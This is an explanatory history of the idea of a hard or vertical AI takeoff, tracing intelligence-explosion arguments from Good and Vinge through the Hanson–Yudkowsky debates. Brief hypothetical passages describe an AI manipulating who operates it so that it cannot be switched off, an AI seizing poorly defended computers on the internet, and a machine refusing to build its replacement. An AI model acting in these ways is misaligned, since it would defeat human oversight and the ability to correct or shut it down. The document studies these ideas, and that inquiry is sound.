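# Vertical takeoff in AI: the idea of a hard takeoff and the history of intelligence-explosion arguments

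## What do people mean by a hard or vertical takeoff?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the passage from AI that roughly matches people to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks. A hard takeoff, or fast takeoff, would happen too quickly for outsiders to respond, and authors put its length anywhere from minutes to months. A soft takeoff, or slow takeoff, would last years or decades, with large effects visible along the way. "Vertical takeoff" usually means the hard kind, and the term comes from picturing a graph on which AI's capability turns straight up.

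People take the possibility seriously because AI research is intellectual work. If AI can do that work, it can produce better AI, which can produce still better AI, perhaps at a rising pace. The mathematician I. J. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

### How AI can help to build AI

A modern AI system is a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. To train it, engineers repeatedly run the network on examples or practice tasks, measure its errors, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce those errors. This takes computing power, or compute, which companies also need to run finished systems and test ideas for new ones. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 10^24 arithmetic operations.

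Algorithms are the methods used to build and train a system, including the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its numbers, and the way of choosing training material. A better algorithm reaches the same capability with less compute, so forecasters often multiply compute by the quality of the algorithms. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define this product as "effective compute". A lab that learns to train the same system with half the operations has doubled its effective compute without buying more chips.

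AI already contributes to this work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists early cases in which researchers have used AI to find better rules for training networks, design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices (the arithmetic that takes up most of a network's running time), write code for new AI systems, and run experiments that improve them.

AI could also help make the material it trains on. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the pseudonymous writer invertedpassion (2026) describes companies that hire an expert in a narrow job, such as cross-border company buyouts, to design a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Labs buy thousands of these environments and train AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) in them. Agents could now do some of the work of building the environments,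 including interviewing the expert.

The number of AI systems matters as well as their skill. Training a system takes far more compute than running it, so a company that has just finished training has enough machines to run many copies. Alexander quotes a rough example from Tom Davidson, a researcher who models takeoffs. Suppose a company trains a human-level system with 10^32 operations over four months, then uses a tenth of that computing power to run copies of it. If each copy needs 10^16 operations a second, the company gets about 100 million artificial researchers. How much they would get done is less clear, since they would all be waiting for the same limited compute to run their experiments.

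In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes the loop as one in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the added labour raises total research effort, and the added effort yields more capable AI. He also distinguishes takeoff from timelines, which people often merge. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will be able to do all of AI research. A takeoff forecast is about how progress goes from there, in particular whether it accelerates until it reaches superintelligence. The two forecasts can change by different amounts. In November 2026, a report on the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shifted Davidson strongly towards short timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion.

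### A loose vocabulary

Much of the debate took place on the forum LessWrong, whose wiki describes takeoff as a process that starts from some threshold, often "human-level", and ends with a system able to control the fate of civilization. By its definitions, a soft takeoff takes years or decades, and a hard takeoff takes minutes, days or months. An older version of the entry, LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, described takeoff as a point in the future instead of a process. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses takeoff to mean something like AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, but concedes that the criteria are generally ambiguous.

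So "takeoff" may mean a moment, a growth in ability or a growth in influence. The slides on compute give separate speeds for "capabilities takeoff" and "impact takeoff" because ability and influence can grow at different rates. An AI system might outdo every expert in the laboratory long before hospitals or factories made much use of it.

"Foom" is more or less a synonym for hard takeoff. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, the word may imitate the sound of a substance instantly swelling to a huge volume. The site links the word to a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who argued that takeoff would be sudden and happen inside one system, and the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that it would be more gradual and widespread.

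"Hard takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" should mean different things. "Hard" describes a speed, while an "intelligence explosion" is a mechanism, AI designing better AI, that can run slowly. AISafety.info's editors note that human engineers might make a leap big enough for a hard takeoff without any AI self-improvement, and that self-improvement might start gradually. Many writers ignore the difference. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, gives "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as terms for the same event.

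"Recursive self-improvement", the phrase for AI improving AI with each improvement helping to make the next, covers an even wider range. Ord applies it to everything from people doing almost all the work to people doing none, and he includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. By that definition it has already begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined the full version more strictly, as AI that can repeatedly help to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance, and judged in August 2026 that the industry had not met that standard.

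Salvaggio (2026) complains in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even the "self" is unclear. Ord uses it to cover both a system that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that no single moment marks the start of recursive self-improvement, though he still finds it useful to talk about a point where it has clearly begun in earnest. So two people may disagree about whether AI "is self-improving" while agreeing on every fact about what the labs are doing.

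### Three questions inside the word "fast"

Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, collected about a dozen definitions after finding that people who argued for "fast" or "slow" takeoff often meant something quite different from what he had assumed. Most of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish how long takeoff lasts, whether capability grows continuously or in jumps, and whether one project gets far ahead of all the others.

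In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) counts a takeoff of up to a year as fast. A commenter on LessWrong observed that one person uses "slow" to mean more than ten years and another uses it to mean more than six months. An eight-month takeoff is therefore hard by the definition on LessWrong's wiki, moderate for Bostrom, fast for Naam, and slow for someone who uses the six-month threshold.

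Whether a takeoff counts as hard also depends on where you start measuring. By Alexander's account, Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. In the same forecast, he expected AI to take 1 to 12 months to go from matching human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to very significantly surpassing them.

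A discontinuity is a sudden jump in capability. One would occur if a single insight turned programs that only match patterns into programs that can reason, and capability rose overnight from far below human level to human level or beyond. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain, so an advance that delivers ten years of progress at the earlier rate all at once is a ten-year discontinuity. Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if it runs roughly in line with what people would have expected from extrapolating past progress.

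Extrapolation is an unreliable test of whether a change was continuous, as Barnett admits, because the answer depends on which period of history the forecaster extrapolates from. Someone who extended the progress of the 1700s into the 1800s would have missed the industrial revolution.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead defined takeoff speed by economic growth in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the world economy's recent pace, so even his "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval. The definition doesn't cover the possibility that output never doubles within a year, which Barnett labels "no takeoff". According to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, AI might also improve gradually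 yet barely affect economic output until shortly before it transformed the economy, and Christiano's test would then classify that gradual progress as a fast takeoff.

In Yudkowsky's picture, one system quickly becomes so competent that the rest of the world cannot control it. Hanson doubted that one project, or even a few, would outstrip everyone else. But as Barnett points out, Hanson also argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months. People call his view "slow takeoff" because the growth would be widely shared, even though it would be fast. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion think the whole argument is about whether one project pulls ahead, since a lone winner raises fears about power that a general boom does not.

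### Gradual and quick at once

A takeoff can be continuous and still be over in months. Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski. Hypothetically, if the pace of AI research doubled every two months, there would be no sudden leap in any single week, but after a year research would be 64 times as fast, and a week would produce what had once taken more than a year.

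In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon suspects that a smooth takeoff would tend to arrive sooner than a sudden one, because AI would speed up AI research all along instead of mostly near the end. Raemon worried that policymakers who heard "slow" would conclude they had plenty of time, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements. Others in the discussion objected that "smooth" sounds just as reassuring. Another suggestion was to state the timescale, as in "months-long takeoff" or "years-long takeoff". People would then have to give a number, though they would still need to say when the takeoff starts.

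### Singularities, asymptotes and the word "vertical"

The oldest alternative to the term "takeoff" is "singularity". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge made it famous as a name for a technological change so great that nobody before it can predict or understand what comes after. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized it further with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045.

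The software entrepreneur Brad Templeton thought "singularity" was a poor name. In a 2008 blog post, *Better word than "singularity"*, he complained that it confuses people who know the mathematical meaning and conveys nothing to everyone else. He explained Vinge's metaphor, which was about comprehension, by saying that an educated hunter-gatherer could function in modern society but *Homo erectus* could not, however much it was taught. After the singularity, he said, people would be in the position of *Homo erectus*. He proposed "The Takeoff" instead because everyone knows the word, it suggests leaving the ground with a sudden acceleration, and specialists were already speaking of hard and soft takeoffs.

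He only partly succeeded. AISafety.info's editors report that AI safety researchers no longer use "singularity" much. The heads of AI companies do use it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) points out that Altman and Kurzweil mean different things by the word. Kurzweil had in mind an unmistakable break, while Altman means a change that begins when people are still in control and daily life seems normal.

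"Vertical takeoff" has no settled definition and no known coiner. People use it in two senses, and only one of them is mathematical.

Strictly, growth is vertical if its curve approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote, at some finite date, passing every finite level before then. Mathematicians also call this a singularity, and Ord uses the word only in that sense. Andreas Ehn, a commenter on Templeton's post, showed how it could happen. Suppose people need two years to double the speed of computers, and machines as clever as people then take over the job. Their first doubling takes two years, but the machines then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. These intervals add up to four years, so the speed passes every finite value by the end of the fourth year. Ehn granted that this requires computation to have no physical limits, which he called a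 big assumption. Templeton replied to another commenter who liked the asymptote that a very large increase is still nothing compared to infinity.

Loosely, "vertical" means very steep, but how steep a curve looks depends on the scale of the graph. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and is 1 today. It was about 0.001 ten years ago and will be 1,024 in ten years. On an ordinary graph of those twenty years, the curve looks flat up to today and very steep by the end. A graph drawn ten years from now, with the scale adjusted to fit, would look exactly the same. An exponential curve keeps getting steeper but doesn't become vertical at any date.

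In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) used the shape of exponential curves to reassure readers. He wrote that the takeoff had started, and that AI tools that help to build better AI were already a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement, but that living through it would probably feel manageable. Exponential progress, he argued, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is one smooth curve. This is true at every point on every exponential, and the curve ahead would have looked just as steep in 2020, so his remark is not evidence for or against a hard takeoff.

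Altman's essay also raises the possibility of AI letting researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month. The percentage rate of progress would then rise. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, the line would bend upward.

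## Who first argued that machines could set off an intelligence explosion?

I. J. Good usually gets the credit, and the written record supports that. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers traces the basic argument to Good's 1965 paper, but Good had published the core of it in 1959. The mathematicians Alan Turing and John von Neumann had come close to making the argument before then.

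### Turing and von Neumann

The fear that machines will overtake people is older than the computer. Muehlhauser's timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) starts with the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and ought to destroy every machine. In 1951 Turing described ways in which computers might learn, and concluded that once machine thinking had started, it probably "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. However, he based this on machines that learn rather than machines that design better machines.

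In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann proposed that there is a critical level of complexity for machines that build other machines. Below that level, a machine can build only machines simpler than itself, so each generation is worse than the last. Once a machine is above it, it can build others that are more complex and "of higher potentialities than itself", and the process can become explosive. Muehlhauser thinks this comes very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. But von Neumann was discussing complexity and reproduction, and a complex machine isn't necessarily intelligent.

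Von Neumann also seems to have been the first to speak of a coming "singularity". In 1958, the year after von Neumann's death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, although people often cite the remark as the origin of the idea that superintelligent AI will transform the world. Ulam's account supports Vinge's reading, since it mentions technology and changes in how people live but no superhuman minds.

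### Good's argument, step by step

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) briefly argued that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" will clearly follow.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how an intelligence explosion might happen. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and one to match the baby Isaac Newton for a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good used "explosive" to mean that progress would be far faster than in any science before. He expected medicine,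 for example, to make giant strides every month.

The best-known version came in 1965. As Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, presented it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People can build an "ultraintelligent" machine, meaning one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
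3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and the step repeats.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument is strong through step 3. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than itself. Good wrote that an explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no argument that the later improvements would be large or fast enough to produce one.

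Machines could keep improving forever without becoming much more capable. Suppose the first redesign adds 50 points to some score of ability, the second adds 25, the third 12.5, and each later one half as much as the last. Every machine scores higher than the one before it, but none ever gains more than 100 points over the starting score. Progress can also slow down because each design takes longer. If each machine is 10 percent more capable than its designer, but each design takes twice as long as the last, starting with one month, then ten rounds take about 85 years and produce a machine only 2.6 times as capable as the original. Good's premises are compatible with both cases. To rule them out, he would have needed to show that designers improve faster than the design problems get harder, and most of the later dispute is about whether they do.

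Good did offer a reason to think that ultraintelligence would come soon after human-level AI. The scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that engineers who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. That is plausible, since a genius doesn't have a much bigger brain than other people. But the argument covers only the first step past human level, and later steps might cost more.

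Good also considered ways the process might fail to start. A selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, as one did in a science fiction story he had read. He answered that it could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment. Good allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, and suggested that if there was one, specially bred human geniuses might find a way through it. An editor of the volume cautioned that some problems, such as psychical research, might resist even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

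### "The last invention"

Good opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He said surprisingly little to defend this. He wrote that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that although machines would create social problems, they might also solve them, along with the problems "created by microbes and men".

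Good was less optimistic than his first sentence suggests. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, because the human race might become redundant. In 1959 he had named the two possible outcomes as Utopia and extermination.

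Good's most famous line is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is a little circular, because people would need the machine's cooperation to learn how to secure that cooperation. Good seems to have grown more worried about control. In a 1970 piece that Muehlhauser quotes, he explained why being ready to switch off the power might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men who didn't fear losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to work out safeguards, and hoped people would have discussed them thoroughly by 1980.

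### What Vinge changed

Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" for this event in a short 1983 essay in *Omni* magazine, and gave the idea its standard form in 1993, at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge adapted the runaway process from Good and the word from von Neumann.

Vinge wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, progress would produce a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed, and would then level off.

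Vinge also dropped Good's assumption that the superhuman mind would be a deliberately designed machine. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, but so might a large network together with its users, a person very closely linked to a computer, or a person whose intellect biologists had improved. The number of routes made him more confident that one of them would work. He thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. The extra routes make superhuman intelligence more likely, but they don't all support an explosion equally, since it's much easier to see how a program might redesign itself in a week than how a generation of cleverer biologists might.

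Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that the change would be quick. Natural selection tests solutions in the world itself, which takes many lives and generations. People can imagine the results of an action, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected minds that run such simulations at much higher speeds to surpass people as people surpassed other animals. He thought the transition would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wondered what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards.

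Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind, not just a faster one. A dog's mind running at enormous speed, he said, might live through a thousand years without reaching any human insight. He expected the strong kind, and concluded that people living beforehand could not foresee what would follow. He said science fiction writers had noticed this first, when their attempts to extrapolate honestly ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

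Vinge was more pessimistic than Good about control. He wrote that a machine of the sort Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also described how his prediction could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Progress in hardware might then level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to continue it, and machines would never start designing better machines.

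### The 1998 discussion

By the late 1990s, people were using "singularity" for many different futures. Robin Hanson (1998) tried to clarify the term in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, inviting 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's version. Good did not comment, but thirteen others did, and Vinge replied to each of them. For two weeks in September, anyone could also join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

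Many commentators objected to Vinge's claim that a superhuman world would be unknowable. People often said, in the kind of analogy Vinge favoured, that humans would be to superhumans as insects are to humans. Hal Finney (1998), in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, answered that insects predict humans rather well in the few respects that matter to an insect. A butterfly, for example, avoids large animals, some of which would catch it. People might likewise predict some simple things about superhumans without understanding their thoughts.

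Vinge softened his position, claiming only that progress under superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He still had an intuition in favour of the stronger view, but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it. He now found it increasingly plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person, but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition supplied by the processes beneath it.

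Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, thought that speed was the more important issue. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might well appear if our descendants kept improving their technology for a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting that it would probably appear within a few years. Hanson took the evolutionary analogy to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and he saw two problems with it. Progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and computers had become enormously faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

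Finney answered the second point by suggesting that computers might so far have added too little to humanity's total thinking power to make a difference, but would dominate the total within a few decades if trends continued. Hanson replied that even then, if computing power kept growing at its usual rate, the total would double about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

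Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a steeper curve, the same series of ever shorter doublings that Andreas Ehn later used to illustrate an asymptote. Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec expressed similar reasoning in equations. Hanson objected that the series assumes more thinking brings proportionally faster doublings, and that history doesn't support this. He didn't expect the doubling time to halve if the number of people working on computer hardware doubled the next year. Yudkowsky agreed that the series did not describe a plausible situation and said he had meant it only to illustrate positive feedback. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that this feedback already existed, since engineers used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why that would produce exponential growth, but not why the growth would be explosive.

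Nick Bostrom had used the word "Verticality" for extremely rapid change, an early use of the image behind "vertical takeoff". Vinge called such change just a "plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and said he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He still expected a "superfast" transition, but wrote that a soft takeoff would be much safer and that he hoped for one.

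In a later message to the list, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity at all. He ranked a very hard takeoff, arising from vast numbers of small connected computers, as the most likely single scenario. He ranked no singularity second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Vinge had described this failure in a half-serious law he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If ten times the hardware adds one unit of effectiveness, a thousand times the hardware adds only three, so even exponential growth in hardware would improve software by the same small amount each year. He didn't claim that the law was true, but he would bet on it if programmers kept engineering every step of their systems. He thought the singularity was probably on its way if powerful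 systems began to come from unpredictable, more biological methods.

None of this satisfied Hanson. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote, conceding that he had been wrong to expect a specific theory. As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come when superhumans did, and would not elaborate on or defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. Yudkowsky thought Vinge was right but too abstract, and had already told Hanson that a real debate would need a specific model with assumptions that people could challenge.

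## How did "hard takeoff" become an argument about self-improving AI?

In September 1998, Vinge ranked a "very hard takeoff" as the most likely scenario, but he was thinking of vast numbers of small connected computers. Less than three years later, Yudkowsky was using "hard takeoff" to mean a single mind becoming superintelligent within days or hours by redesigning itself. Hanson spent much of late 2008 arguing against this version, and people still often have it in mind when they talk about takeoff.

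### The phrase on the mailing lists

It's unclear who coined "hard takeoff". Yudkowsky (1998) wrote in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, posted to the Extropians list on 12 September, that enhancing human intelligence would have "a relatively long takeoff time". Three days later, Vinge used both "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" in a message that Hanson forwarded to the list. He didn't define either term, so he may have expected readers to know them already.

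Vinge applied the terms to every route to superhuman intelligence. He saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff if AI came first, but expected a very gentle takeoff if humanity and its machines slowly merged into a kind of superorganism. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he said a soft takeoff would take years and a hard one perhaps less than 100 hours, without obvious warning signs. He compared the start of a hard takeoff to an avalanche, and thought an innocent experiment or an arms race might set off such a takeoff.

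By 2002 the terms were ordinary jargon on the list. Yudkowsky's *Re: singularity logic loop* (2002) answered a message in which a member called spike66 recalled people at a conference discussing "soft takeoff, hard takeoff, etc." In the hardest version spike66 knew of, which he associated with Yudkowsky, an AI would write all its remaining software in the last few minutes, then move every living mind into a simulation so smoothly that nobody noticed.

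By then, Yudkowsky had defined a hard takeoff in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) as a mind going from human-level intelligence or below to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". A table in the same work gives the time as "weeks or hours" and lists "months or years" as slow. So an eight-month takeoff, which is hard by the definition on LessWrong's wiki, would be slow by Yudkowsky's 2001 table.

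In the table, Yudkowsky also calls a hard takeoff the "conservative" assumption, meaning conservative in the engineering sense. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue might cautiously assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should assume ten times as much. Similarly, an AI design that stays safe through a hard takeoff will probably stay safe through a slow one. This argument supports preparing for a hard takeoff but doesn't show that one is likely. Yudkowsky did expect one, though, because of how he thought people would build AI.

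### Seed AI

Yudkowsky thought they would build a "seed AI", a term that LessWrong's *seed ai* credits to him. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described it as an AI that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself to become more intelligent. It then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it surpasses people. He wanted to finish one by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared nanotechnology weapons might wipe out humanity first. His original plan relied on volunteers and a whole new industry to develop the AI in the open, but he later decided a private research team might be enough.

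The nearest thing to a seed AI at the time was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It consisted mostly of heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which could modify the others. For example, one rule changed "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate cases close to extremes". Many of the modified rules crashed, and Eurisko discarded them. It produced some original results in games and chip design, but it had no general intelligence.

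Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argued that a seed AI would be unlike anything before it. Natural selection improves genes but stays much the same itself. In human culture, people add to a stock of knowledge, which makes more knowledge easier to get, but their brains have barely changed. He called both processes "weakly self-improving" because the thing doing the improving is roughly constant. He thought a seed AI would be "strongly self-improving" because improving its design would also make it better at designing.

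This difference is real, but it doesn't guarantee a hard takeoff. Each time a program improved itself, the gain could be smaller than the last, and its progress could level off, like that of the machines in the previous section that never gain more than 100 points. Yudkowsky wrote in his paper that growth in human culture does not show that a seed AI would improve even exponentially in its early stages, or that it would improve only exponentially later. He also warned that recursive self-improvement was no shortcut to AI, because a program would need to be fairly intelligent before it could improve itself much.

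He expected the work to pass gradually from people to the AI. At first the AI would do no more than an optimizing compiler, which makes programs run faster without changing what they do. Later it would improve a few of its own components, and then take over a significant part of the work while the programmers still supplied nearly all the creativity. Eventually it would make the same kinds of improvements as the programmers, though not as well. It could become useful before it matched people overall, because a program doesn't get bored and can carry out a long series of simple steps very quickly.

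Yudkowsky gave hardware as one reason the last part would be so fast. He suggested that a project with an important result might attract enough money for a much larger cluster of computers, perhaps giving the AI hundreds of times as much computing power. The prefrontal cortex grew about sixfold, relative to that of other primates, in the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years.

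Yudkowsky's other reason was that he expected progress to come in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", as he had told Hanson in *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998). In his view, if a gain in intelligence makes an AI efficient enough to find the next gain, the AI improves rapidly until it reaches another bottleneck. Otherwise, it is stuck until people improve the code or add computers. He saw the same pattern in the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons (the early modern humans of Europe) and in the history of AI, which he described as a few big wins among many useless failures.

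In a middle case, each gain might let the AI find the next one, but only after six months of work. The AI would then improve steadily, without a sudden jump.

Hanson raised three objections in the same exchange. First, smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they try the easy ones first, so the remaining ones are harder. Second, the whole world economy improves together, rather than one creature improving itself. Third, big, easy improvements are very rare, so most growth comes from accumulating small ones. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long stream of easy improvements when nothing similar ever had.

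### The 2008 debate

Ten years later they returned to the question in a long series of blog posts, collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite the process that produces its own intelligence would complete a feedback loop that evolution and human science had left incomplete, and that one project might therefore leap ahead of the world. Hanson thought that innovations are mostly small and spread through trade and copying too quickly for one project to outrun everyone else.

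Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another and plans to keep the improvements to itself. Its staff will use the tools to make better tools, and repeat this until their costs are so low that they can enter and dominate most industries. He asked readers to imagine themselves as investors and say what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He said that such mutual improvement happens often but usually runs out quickly, and that no more than three such bursts in all of history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

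Hanson's best example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart was right about a great deal, and in 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Hanson thought that if a loop of self-improving tools could ever carry a small group past everyone else, this was the ideal case. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even visiting the future and seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because tools need "thousands of small insights" that usually come from a large community of builders and users.

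Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He emphasized "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work, and how steeply its advantages then accumulate. A mouse and a hypertext system may help an engineer work faster, but the engineer still has the same brain, whereas an AI that improved its own reasoning would use that better reasoning in the next round of work.

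This reply explains why Engelbart's failure doesn't rule out a takeoff, but it doesn't show that an AI would succeed. Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood "recursivity", and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. He had pointed out in 1998 that people also slowly accumulate better ways of modifying themselves and their societies.

Yudkowsky's best example was the human brain. Our ancestors took over the world without trading with other animals. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had succeeded where Engelbart failed. Hanson accepted that some early innovations had produced extreme winners. For example, the form of life that all known organisms share seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. But he noted that the gains from farming and industry had spread much more widely, which he attributed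 mainly to information becoming much "leakier". An animal species can't copy another's brain, but a firm can copy a rival's product, hire the rival's engineers or buy the same parts.

To make the disagreement more precise, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be larger when competitors start with unequal resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller when firms depend on one another for supplies, share technical standards, or learn each other's secrets. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added some of his own, including that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and defend them against other AIs, which would turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

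So Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed about which conditions favour a single winner, but disagreed about which would hold for AI. History couldn't settle the disagreement, because Hanson's cases all involve human minds of roughly constant ability, and Yudkowsky's best case involves brains that took millions of years to evolve.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years after the debate, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to state the question so that researchers could answer it with evidence. An AI could use its thinking to get more computing power or better algorithms, which would let it do more or better thinking. Yudkowsky asked how large this gain would be relative to the thinking invested, and whether it would hold up over repeated rounds. He called these gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Good's argument works only if these returns are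 high enough, which Good hadn't shown.

Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with the first man-made nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron could split uranium atoms, which released more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to is called *k*. The chain reaction cannot sustain itself if *k* is below 1, but the number of neutrons grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

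Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. They multiplied this slowly because about 0.6 percent of them emerged late, from the breakdown of leftover fragments, and *k* exceeded 1 only with these late neutrons included. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Each neutron would have led to just as many new ones, but growth would have been about 1,200 times as fast because each generation took less time. How quickly an AI improves likewise depends both on how much it gains from each round of self-improvement and on how long the round takes.

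Yudkowsky said that he didn't mean this as an argument by analogy, and he described different outcomes for different returns. A *k* below 1 leads to an "intelligence fizzle". Many search problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step of improvement, so an AI that invests an amount of work *w* might gain only log(*w*). If *w* is a million, the AI gains 6 units, using logarithms to base 10. If it adds those 6 units to its million and tries again, it gains 6.0000026 units, so reinvestment has achieved almost nothing. With returns this low, millions of copies of John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one.

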